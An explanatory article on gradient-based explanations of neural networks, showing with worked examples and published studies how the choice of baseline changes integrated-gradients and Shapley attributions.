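# How baselines and normalisation affect gradient-based explanations of neural networks

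## What does a gradient-based explanation compute, and what is a baseline?

A gradient-based explanation of a neural network is a list of numbers, one for each feature of an input, that divides the credit for one output of the network among those features. The features are pixels if the network grades eye disease from a photograph of the retina, or values such as income and age if it scores loan applications. Each number is called the feature's attribution, and it is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it. Engineers use these lists to debug models, and a doctor might use one to check whether a diagnosis is based on the lesion or on something beside it.

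The gradient measures how fast a network's output changes as a feature changes slightly. Software for training networks already computes gradients routinely, so an explanation built from them takes little computation. A gradient alone does not show how much a feature contributed to the output, because a contribution has to be measured against some other value of the feature. For example, we can only say how much an applicant's income contributed to a loan score by comparing it with another income. The input that supplies the comparison is called the baseline, or the reference in some papers, and changing it can produce quite different attributions for the same network and input.

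### One function, one output

A trained network is a function F that takes an input x = (x_1, …, x_n) and returns one or more numbers. An image classifier returns a score for each class, but an explanation must be computed for a single number, the explained output. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call this output the target neuron and note that in classification people usually choose the output for the correct class.

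Papers differ in which network output they explain. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the network as a function with values between 0 and 1, which suits a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the raw class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Two people who explain the same classification of the same photograph may therefore be explaining different functions.

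The gradient of F at x has one slope per feature, written ∂F/∂x_i. Each slope is the change in F per unit change in x_i when x_i changes very slightly and the other features stay fixed.

### Even a linear model needs a baseline

The easiest model to explain is a weighted sum, F(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + c, whose slope with respect to x_i is w_i everywhere. Ancona and colleagues give a financial example in which two investments, x_1 and x_2, grow in ten years to a capital of 1.05x_1 + 10x_2. An investor can use the slopes, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next dollar, but the slopes alone don't show where the final capital came from. An investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the $10,000 as $1,000, evidently a slip.) The first investment therefore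 contributes far more, even though its slope is smaller.

The $105,000 already contains a baseline, namely an investment of nothing. Suppose the investor would have put $95,000 into the first investment anyway, and nothing into the second. Compared with that plan, the first contributes 1.05 × 5,000 = $5,250 and the second still contributes $10,000, so the ranking flips. In general, write b for the baseline and subtract its output from the output at x:

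F(x) − F(b) = w_1(x_1 − b_1) + … + w_n(x_n − b_n)

The constant c cancels and each remaining term contains only one feature, so the attribution of feature i is w_i(x_i − b_i). The only choice left is b. Writing the attribution as w_ix_i still uses a baseline, with b_i = 0. Zero is a sensible point of comparison for money but hardly for blood pressure.

Sundararajan and colleagues base the need for a baseline on how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with a case in which the supposed cause was absent. A network usually can't take an input with a feature missing, because every pixel must have some value. An ordinary input therefore has to represent the absence, and for object recognition they use a black image.

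### A slope at one point can miss the effect

With a real network the slopes change from point to point, so w_i needs a replacement. The simplest candidate is the slope at the input itself, which gives the method called gradient × input:

attribution of feature i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i, with the slope taken at x

Gradient × input estimates how far the output would fall if a feature went to zero and the slope stayed the same all the way. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the change in output when the input is set to zero. The formula does not mention a baseline, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it implicitly uses an all-zero input as one. The bare gradient has no baseline, which they consider a weakness because the gradient describes the output only in the immediate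 neighbourhood of the input.

The guess can go badly wrong. Much of a modern network consists of units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Sundararajan and colleagues take a network with a single feature and a single ReLU:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At the baseline x = 0, the output is 1 − 1 = 0. It rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1 at x = 1, and then stays flat. At the input x = 2, the output is therefore 1 and the slope is 0, so gradient × input gives 2 × 0 = 0. But x is the only feature, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, so an attribution of zero is wrong as an account of that change. This problem is usually called saturation.

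Shrikumar and colleagues show that deleting features one at a time, instead of using slopes, can also fail. In their network, two inputs, both equal to 1, feed an output that levels off once their sum reaches 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged, so each looks useless by itself, even though setting both to zero would lower the output.

Gradient × input can also overstate an input's contribution. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs zero until x exceeds 10. Just above that threshold, the output is barely above zero, but the gradient has jumped from 0 to 1, so gradient × input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10.

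### Averaging the slopes: integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, uses the slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

The first factor is the change in feature i from its baseline value to its actual value. The point b + α(x − b) moves along a straight line from the baseline at α = 0 to the explained input at α = 1. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its two values. The integral is the average slope of F with respect to feature i along this line, because α runs over an interval of length 1. For a linear model, this average is w_i, so the formula returns w_i(x_i − b_i).

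In the saturated example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in the output. In the network with two inputs, starting from zeros, both slopes are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each input receives 1/2. For the ReLU that switches on at 10, the attribution just past the threshold is tiny, as it should be, because the slope is 0 along almost the whole line.

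### Completeness and its proof

The attributions in these cases add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and integrated gradients has it in general. The proof takes a few lines. Define a function of the single variable α by following F along the line:

g(α) = F(b + α(x − b)), so that g(0) = F(b) and g(1) = F(x)

As α grows, feature i moves at the constant speed x_i − b_i. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum, over all features, of each feature's speed times the slope of F with respect to it:

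g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − b_i) × ∂F/∂x_i (b + α(x − b))

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that the integral of a slope is the total change. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

F(x) − F(b) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σ_i IG_i

ReLUs give F kinks where its slope is undefined, but the argument still holds if the line meets these kinks only at isolated points, because isolated points add nothing to an integral.

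The proof of completeness does not require the path to be straight. Sarpong and Commey stress that any smooth path from b to x gives attributions with the same total, but the amount assigned to each feature depends on the path. A reason to choose the straight line is that, as Sundararajan and colleagues prove, it is the only path that always gives two features equal attributions when the function treats them interchangeably and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

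### Switching features one at a time: the Shapley value

An older answer to the problem of division comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley asked in the 1950s how players should split what they earn together. Applied to a model, the recipe runs as follows. Start at the baseline. Put the features in some order and switch them one after another from their baseline values to their actual values, noting how far the output moves at each switch. Do this for every possible order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average movement at its switch:

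φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [F(just after switching i) − F(just before switching i)]

Here n! is the number of possible orders of n features. Within any one order, each movement starts where the previous one stopped, so the movements add up to F(x) − F(b). Their averages over all orders therefore add up to F(x) − F(b) too, which makes the Shapley value complete. The Shapley value uses no gradients and works for models that have none, such as decision trees. We include it here because, like integrated gradients, it needs a baseline.

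For a linear model, switching feature i from b_i to x_i changes the output by w_i(x_i − b_i) regardless of the order in which features are switched, so the Shapley value is also w_i(x_i − b_i). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives this formula with the feature's average over the data in place of b_i, assuming that the features are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives the same formula for the version of the Shapley value that fills in missing features while ignoring their correlation with the known ones.

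In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe several versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they define an absent feature. They object that these versions share a name but give very different results. They call the version described above, which uses a single baseline input, Baseline Shapley.

They also explain how the Shapley value relates to integrated gradients. With two features, the baseline and the explained input are opposite corners of a rectangle. The Shapley value averages over the two routes along the edges, each of which changes one feature at a time. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, changing both features together. If we split each feature's change into many small steps and shuffle all the steps together, the random routes get closer to the diagonal as the number of steps grows. For a smooth function, the Shapley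 value computed from these steps converges to integrated gradients.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods give the same attributions for any differentiable function that is a sum of single-feature terms and plain products of different features, such as x_1x_2. Squaring one feature in such a product is enough to make them differ. By their formulas, for x_1 × x_2² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each feature, while integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x_1 and 2/3 to x_2.

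The gap between integrated gradients and the Shapley value can be wider. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x_1, x_2), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x_1, which sets the minimum, while the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two inputs. The researchers concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. In practice the gap may often be modest. Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to simulated data from two known functions and found that the gaps were not excessively big, though they call these simulations limited.

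### A worked example

Take the function

f(x1, x2) = 3x1 − 2x2 + x1x2 + 4

and explain it at the input (2, 1), where f = 6 − 2 + 2 + 4 = 10. Let the baseline be (0, 0), where f = 4. A complete method then has 6 to divide, not 10. The remaining 4 is there before either feature moves, and neither of them gets credit for it.

Because of the product, each slope depends on the other feature. The slope is 3 + x2 for x1 and −2 + x1 for x2, which gives 4 and 0 at the input. Gradient × input therefore assigns 2 × 4 = 8 to x1 and 1 × 0 = 0 to x2, as though x2 did not affect the output.

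Integrated gradients averages each input's slope along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), whose points are (2α, α). The slope for x1 is 3 + α, which rises from 3 to 4 and averages 3.5, so x1 receives 2 × 3.5 = 7. The slope for x2 is −2 + 2α, which rises from −2 to 0 and averages −1, so x2 receives 1 × (−1) = −1. The two attributions sum to 6.

The two methods differ in how they attribute the product x1x2, which equals 2 at the input. Without this term, both would give attributions of 6 and −2. Integrated gradients adds 1 to each feature's attribution. Gradient × input adds the full 2 to each, so it counts the product twice and its attributions sum to 8.

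The Shapley value averages each input's effect over the two possible orders of switching x1 and x2. If x1 switches first, f rises from 4 to 10 and stays there when x2 follows, so x1 contributes 6 and x2 contributes 0. If x2 switches first, f drops from 4 to 2 and then rises to 10, so x2 contributes −2 and x1 contributes 8. The averages are 7 for x1 and −1 for x2. These match integrated gradients, as the result of Feng and colleagues requires for a function whose most complex term is a plain product.

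For a real network nobody solves the integral by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it by taking the slopes at m equally spaced points, the last of them the input itself, and averaging. With a baseline of zeros and m = 1 this is exactly gradient × input. The worked example shows how the crude answer turns into the exact one:

| Number of steps m | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | Sum |
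|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient × input) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 7 |
| 20 | 7.05 | −0.95 | 6.1 |
| 300 | 7.003 | −0.997 | 6.007 |
| exact integral | 7 | −1 | 6 |

In their experience, 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, although a machine translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness can be used to check the number of steps, because more are needed if the attributions do not add up to roughly F(x) − F(b).

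### Baseline, scale and total

The numbers 7 and −1 depend on choices that readers cannot see from the numbers alone. The most obvious is the baseline, (0, 0), which determined both the 6 to be divided and the line along which the slopes were averaged.

The slopes also depend on the scale of the inputs and of the output. Recording an object's weight in grams instead of kilograms divides the slope for that input by a thousand, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Explaining a probability instead of a class score changes the function F, and therefore its slopes.

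Attributions are often divided by their total as a last step to get percentages. Dividing 7 and −1 by their sum of 6 gives about 117% and −17%, which are hard to read as portions of a whole. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46% of the prediction score for one molecule and all other pairs −3%. By completeness, integrated gradients attributions sum to the score minus the baseline's score, so the 46% is a percentage of the score itself only if the baseline's score is close to zero. They recommend choosing such a baseline, but in the worked example the baseline's output is 4, so the 7 attributed to x1 is about 117% of the change in output and 70% of the output itself.

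## How much do attributions change when the baseline changes?

The attributions of 7 and −1 in the worked example hold only for the baseline (0, 0). A baseline affects attributions in three ways, two of which appear in that example. It sets the total to be divided among the inputs, F(x) − F(b), and it fixes one end of the line along which integrated gradients averages the slopes.

The baseline also determines the change in each feature, x_i − b_i, which the method multiplies by the average slope. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, its attribution is zero, however steep the slope. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) likewise separates this change from the slopes accumulated along the line.

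### The worked example with two new baselines

In f = 3x1 − 2x2 + x1x2 + 4, the slope for x1 is 3 + x2 and the slope for x2 is −2 + x1. Both change at a steady rate along a straight line, so the average slope is simply the slope at the midpoint between baseline and input. That makes it easy to try other baselines for the same input (2, 1), where f = 10:

| Baseline | f at the baseline | Total to divide | x1: change × average slope | x2: change × average slope |
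|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 6 | 2 × 3.5 = 7 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 10 | 2 × 4.5 = 9 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 |

With the baseline (1, 1), x2 receives zero attribution because it equals 1 in both the baseline and the input. The function still depends on x2, with an average slope of −0.5.

Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2) changes x2's attribution from −1 to +1. The average slope for x2 is −1 with both baselines, but x2 now falls from 2 to 1 instead of rising from 0 to 1, and lowering a feature with a negative slope raises the output. The attribution of x1 grows from 7 to 9, even though its baseline value is still 0, because the slope for x1 depends on x2 and the line now runs through larger values of x2. Changing one feature's baseline value can therefore change another feature's attribution.

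All three rows are correct, and in each the attributions add up to the total. But a reader who sees only the attributions would conclude from one row that x2 lowered the output and from another that it raised it.

Since f is a known formula, we can trust its slopes everywhere. A trained network's slopes are less dependable far from its training data. Sarpong and Commey point out that a line from an all-zero baseline can begin outside the region of the data, where training does not constrain the slopes. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, similarly warn that in weather and climate models the line may pass through physically impossible states even if the baseline and the input are both possible.

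### Four baselines for one climate prediction

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much the baseline can matter on a realistic task. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. All 80 follow the same scenario for greenhouse gases and other outside influences, but each has its own chance fluctuations, such as the timing of El Niño. The researchers trained a small network, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, on temperature maps of 10,512 grid cells. Given the map for one year of one simulation, the network predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. The averaging removes the chance fluctuations, so the network has to learn to ignore them. Its average error on ten simulations held out from training was about 0.07 °C.

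For the 2022 map from one simulation, the network predicts 15.4 °C. The researchers attributed this prediction to the grid cells using four baselines, each with both integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks.

| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Total to divide | Where the main attributions lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | about +15.4 °C | between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
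| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North and South America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the four maps as answers to four questions. With the all-zero baseline, the question is why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and the answer is mainly the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. With the average of 1850–1880 as the baseline, the question is which regions made 2022 warmer than that period by 1.3 °C. The Himalayas are among the most important regions here, although they matter little with the zero baseline. Many areas in the deep tropics stand out only with the zero baseline. The attributions also differ in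 size, so the colour scale for the zero baseline covers a range five times as wide as the others.

In these maps, a region can differ greatly from the baseline in temperature and still receive little attribution. The simulated year 2025 has a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, where its temperatures differ clearly from those in the 2022 map, yet neither method highlights the area. The researchers take this as a sign that the network has learned to disregard El Niño. The high latitudes also contribute little with the 1850–1880 baseline, although they have warmed a lot, perhaps because their temperature varies so much by chance. In both cases x_i − b_i is large, so the average slope must be close to zero.

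For any one baseline, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps, so the choice of baseline mattered far more here than the choice of method. Mamalakis and colleagues explain this agreement by the simple network and nearly linear task. If the network is nearly linear, its gradients hardly vary, so maps for different baselines must differ mostly because x_i − b_i differs. In a more strongly nonlinear network, the change in the path from baseline to input would have a larger effect. The study shows that a new baseline can change a map completely, but it examined only one prediction by one small network, so it does not establish how often that happens.

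### Images and the colour of the baseline

Choosing a baseline is harder for a photograph than it was for the climate researchers, who could name a period to compare with. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) studied this problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, using Inception V4, a network that names the object in a photograph. It correctly classifies over 80% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

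The usual baseline for images is black, so x_i − b_i is zero for every black pixel. Integrated gradients therefore gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, even if the network relies on them. Any other constant-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour. Sturmfels and colleagues describe the method as blind to the baseline colour. They add that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, since an explanation should not highlight missing features. However, a black pixel may be part of the object rather than a missing feature.

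They make the same point with a thought experiment about a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If we use an all-zero baseline to explain why the model rates a patient with a blood sugar level of 0 as high-risk, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, even though such a level would be fatal.

Several other baselines avoid the problem of a single colour, but each brings its own bias:

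- The valid image farthest from the input makes every difference x_i − b_i large, but it contains a lot of information about the original image and so hardly represents missing information.
- A blurred copy gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, because blurring barely changes them.
- An image of random noise will by chance match some of the input's pixels closely, and those pixels get almost no credit.

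Sturmfels and colleagues also tried averaging attributions over many baselines, including images from the training data. The next section covers this method, called expected gradients.

An ablation test compared the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images. For each baseline, the test ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked ones, and recorded how quickly the score for the correct class fell. A faster fall suggests that the network relies on those pixels. The replacement was either a mean value or a blurred version of the pixels. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the replaced pixels were also blurred.

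The test behind this last result favours the blurred baseline. It changes a pixel from x_i to a blurred value, which is the same kind of value that the baseline uses for b_i. Attributions from that baseline divide up the change in output between the blurred and the original image, which is close to what the test measures. A test that replaced pixels with black would similarly favour a black baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether the uniform-noise baseline would do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

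*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) has since proved a version of this point for linear models. Setting feature i to zero changes a linear model's output by w_ix_i, while adding noise to the feature changes the output by w_i times the noise, whatever the value of x_i. A deletion test that fills in zeros gives the best possible score to gradient × input and integrated gradients, among others, while one that adds uniform noise gives the best score to the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it. The paper also reports deletion tests of more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a modern image network, where the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what the test filled in. So how well a baseline does on a removal test depends partly on how the test removes features.

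In a second test, Sturmfels and colleagues replaced a box around the centre of the highlighted area. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random attributions, possibly because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs. They did not name a best baseline.

### Uniform noise does worse on tables

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, made a similar comparison on tabular data. They used five datasets with between 11 and 561 features, covering motion-sensor readings, credit card fraud, crime in American communities, spam emails and defendants' risk of reoffending. They tested integrated gradients, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT (the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network) and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any kind of model. They masked the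 most highly attributed features with random noise and measured how much the model's F1 score fell. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that remains informative when one class is much more common than the other.

All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best everywhere. On the fraud data, every baseline performed equally well. Elsewhere, a constant, a blurred version of the input, Gaussian noise around the input and a sample of training data usually gave competitive results. Uniform noise and the farthest data point often performed little or no better than a random baseline.

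Uniform noise was one of the better baselines for photographs but one of the worst for tables. Haug and colleagues hypothesise that drawing each feature uniformly from its range imitates real tabular data poorly, because the columns differ widely in kind and distribution. The baseline may then lie far from anything the model has learned about. They also hypothesise that the farthest data point, when used as a baseline, may be an outlier.

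The result from Haug and colleagues also bears on the question about uniform noise that Sturmfels and colleagues left open. Haug and colleagues used random noise to remove features, and the uniform-noise baseline still did badly. A baseline's performance therefore cannot depend only on how well it matches the test, although their noise may not have had the same distribution as their baseline.

The good result for the constant baseline also warrants some caution, because Haug and colleagues standardised every continuous feature to have a mean of zero. If the constant is zero, the baseline for those features is an average data point, so the result is little evidence about a zero baseline for raw values such as blood sugar.

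### Koenen and Wright on why methods disagree

The studies by Sturmfels, Haug, Mamalakis and their colleagues date from 2020 to 2022. The ablation tests in the first two measure how useful a ranking of features is, not how much it changes with the baseline. Later work has come closer to measuring that change.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, started from a common complaint, which is that different methods often pick out different features as the most important for the same prediction. They simulated data for which they knew the true effect of every feature. In their first example, the outcome is

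Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise

where X1 averages 0 and X2 averages 2. They trained a network on 2,000 cases and applied integrated gradients to 1,000 others, using first zeros and then the feature averages as the baseline. The change is clearest for X2. With zeros, its attribution should average about 2, and with the averages it should centre on 0.

If the network has learned the formula perfectly, and X1 = 1.5 and X2 = 2.1, a baseline of zeros gives attributions of 1.5 and 2.1, so X2 ranks first. Using the averages as the baseline changes the attributions to 1.5 and 0.1, which makes X2 look almost irrelevant. Koenen and Wright warn that people could choose baselines to manipulate a visualisation in favour of the features they prefer.

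Koenen and Wright then ran simulations with 12 features of various kinds, repeated 200 times. For each feature, they measured how well its attributions correlated with its true effects across the test cases. With standardised inputs, most of the methods that try to divide up the output did well and agreed with each other, though some had trouble with nonlinear effects. When the inputs were not centred on zero, methods with a zero baseline did worse, and using the feature averages as the baseline recovered much of the lost performance. Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines.

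Their measure, a correlation across cases, does not change if we add a constant to all of a feature's attributions. In a model that simply adds up the effects of its features, changing the baseline does just that. The correlation can therefore be perfect even when the ranking of features within a case changes completely. The difference in X2's attribution between two patients would be the same with either baseline, but whether X1 or X2 mattered more to one patient could depend on the baseline.

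Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulations contained no interactions or correlated features. When features interact, changing the baseline shifts attributions by an amount that depends on the input. In the worked example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2) adds x1 to the attribution of x1, so the shift is 2 at the input (2, 1) and would be 10 at (10, 1). Koenen and Wright's conclusion about the main cause of disagreement may therefore not hold for networks that rely heavily on combinations of features.

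### When the baseline makes little difference

Some studies have found only small effects. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, classified mushrooms as poisonous or not and found that the weights and ranks of the top features varied slightly with the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) reports that all the baselines tested on text gave very similar results in performance tests.

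Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, tested two baselines on a network that uses recordings from 19 scalp electrodes to distinguish people with major depression from healthy people. They had data from 70 people in each group. They ranked the electrodes by integrated gradients with each baseline and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. They describe the tau values as consistently high, and the sets of top electrodes also changed little.

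It is not entirely clear which baselines they compared. Their methods section describes an all-zero signal and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, but their results section describes the zero signal and baselines specific to each subject.

Some of this study's methods also made high agreement more likely. The researchers had standardised each channel, so a zero signal and noise with the training data's mean are centred on the same values. They also averaged the absolute attributions over time, over each subject's recordings and then over subjects. This average would hide a sign flip like that of x2, and opposite changes in different recordings could cancel out. The study therefore supports a claim about which electrodes matter overall, but only a much weaker claim about the explanation of any single recording.

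The match was even closer in *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of a large group to its individual members. Using data from the social network Bluesky, the researchers ranked 10,000 agents by the size of their attributions, with either zeros or the population mean as the baseline. Both baselines gave the same top 10 and top 100 in all five runs, and the rank correlations over all the ranked agents were about 1.00. A third baseline, the agents' features on the first day, was more sensitive to daily fluctuations.

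### Recent measurements on image networks

Image networks have continued to show larger effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines using ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet pictures. It scores the attributions with DiffID, for which higher is better. The comparison covers ordinary integrated gradients, the paper's own spectral variant, and guided integrated gradients, which adapts its path to the network.

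| Method | All-zero image | Mean colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Ordinary integrated gradients scores almost twice as high with a blurred image as with zeros. The three methods also rank differently in every column. Guided integrated gradients, for example, is second with zeros, first with the mean colour and last with the blurred image. The paper emphasises the stability of its own method, a result that helps to promote that method. But the change in ranking would matter to anyone choosing between the methods.

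*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests twelve baselines with a modified form of integrated gradients and finds that their effects depend on the network. On one of the paper's quality scores, where higher is better, constant-colour baselines score between 0.587 and 0.591 for the network EVA-02, while uniform noise scores 0.618. For ResNet101, constant colours score between 0.482 and 0.492, while uniform noise scores 0.455. The kind of data therefore cannot fully explain why uniform noise did well in one early study and badly in another, because its effect here differs between two image networks.

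The effect of changing the baseline varies across these results, so no single figure describes it. It seems to be small when the baselines are similar, such as different constant colours for one network, or when researchers average attributions over many inputs before comparing them. It can be large for a single prediction, especially for the sign and rank of a feature whose value is close to one of the baselines.

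### Is it a different question or an unstable answer?

Arguably, none of this is instability. If each baseline corresponds to a different question, we should expect the attributions to differ, just as the distance to a city depends on where we start. Mamalakis and colleagues take this view and regard the choice of baseline as an advantage, since it lets scientists investigate several questions with the same network.

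I think the objection is right about their three historical and future baselines. Someone who compares 2022 with 1850–1880 wants to know where the warming came from, and has no reason to expect the same map from a comparison with the end of the century. The same goes for an applicant who asks why a bank's model scored them below the average customer, and then why it scored them below a neighbour. In both cases a person chose the baseline for a purpose, and the explanation is clear as long as it states the baseline.

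The objection fails when nobody chose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that many implementations use zeros by default. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, uses zeros unless it specifies otherwise, on the grounds that people typically consider zero neutral. Some methods have a built-in baseline, and Mamalakis and colleagues observe that users are often unaware of it. They also report that geoscience applications typically don't discuss the baseline.

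A baseline may set up a comparison that no one would want to make. Higgs and colleagues give an example from the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that researchers use as a miniature model of chaotic weather. In the system's raw coordinates, gradient × input implicitly compares each state with the state in which all three variables are zero. The system never visits that state in its normal course, so a forecaster who reads the attributions as reasons for the forecast is misled, even if every number is correct.

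The objection has a further weakness for images, because black, blurred and noisy baselines are usually all attempts to represent an image without information. Someone who asks what in a photograph made the network label it "goldfinch" is asking one question, and the baselines are different ways of trying to answer it. If they give different answers, the answer is uncertain, and treating each baseline as a separate question would hide that uncertainty.

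When the baseline is random noise, the choice of a particular noise image is arbitrary, so if two draws produce different attributions for the same photograph, the difference is due to chance. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another version of integrated gradients, reviews attempts to reduce this arbitrariness by averaging over many baselines.

A reader who finds out that an explanation used the wrong baseline usually cannot correct it by arithmetic. In a linear model this would be easy, because moving the baseline of feature i from b_i to a_i just adds w_i(b_i − a_i) to its attribution. In the worked example, the features interact. The attributions for the input (2, 1) are 4 and 0 with the baseline (1, 1). To convert them to the baseline (0, 0), we could try adding the attributions for the step from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which are 3.5 and −1.5. This gives 7.5 and −1.5, but the correct attributions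 are 7 and −1. Both pairs add up to 6, but the route through (1, 1) is not a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so it divides the 6 differently. To get the right numbers, the reader has to run the method again from the intended baseline, which requires access to the network.

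## Is there a right baseline?

Rerunning a method from the intended baseline helps only if someone can say what that baseline should be. Researchers have defended five main candidates: an all-zero input, the average of the data, a population of inputs, inputs that get a neutral prediction, and realistic inputs chosen for contrast. They mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about the purpose of comparing an input with a baseline.

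### Zeros and averages

An all-zero baseline requires no data, and sometimes zero does mean "none", as with the investor's money. Black pixels play a similar role in photographs, because we can build up any picture from a black one. But in most data, zero is a value like any other. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, make this case for particle physics, where a network receives measurements of the debris from a collision. Some of these measurements can never be zero, and an angle of zero is just one particular direction. An all-zero input generally corresponds to no physical event, so a comparison with it is hard to interpret.

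A network can favour some classes even when its input is blank. An image classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1 for a black image too, as Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, and nothing forces the network to spread them evenly across the classes.

With the average of the data as the baseline, each difference x_i − b_i measures how far the case is from a typical value. But the average may not be a possible case. If half of a bank's applicants own their home, and ownership is coded as 0 or 1, the baseline value is 0.5, which no applicant can have.

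The average input also need not produce the average output. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, a self-published paper, shows this with the function

F(x1, x2) = (x1 − 1)² + x2

where both features vary independently around an average of 0, with a variance of 1. At the average input (0, 0), the output is 1. But the average output is 2, because the spread of x1 adds 1 to the average of the square. Someone who asks why a case scored above average wants to know about the difference from 2, while the mean baseline divides up the difference from 1.

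### Expected gradients

Instead of choosing one baseline, we can compute integrated gradients from many and average the results. Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 under the name expected gradients:

EG_i(x) = E_b [IG_i(x, b)] = E_{b,α} [(x_i − b_i) × ∂F/∂x_i (b + α(x − b))]

E stands for an average, b is a baseline drawn from some distribution, usually the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. With the right-hand form, a program doesn't have to compute a full integral for every baseline. It can repeatedly draw one baseline and one point on the line from that baseline to x, and compute a single slope at that point. Since the attributions from each baseline add up to F(x) − F(b), their averages add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

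The main reason to average over baselines is to keep any single arbitrary baseline from determining the result. This reduces the problem with black pixels, because most photographs in a sample will have another colour in the same place.

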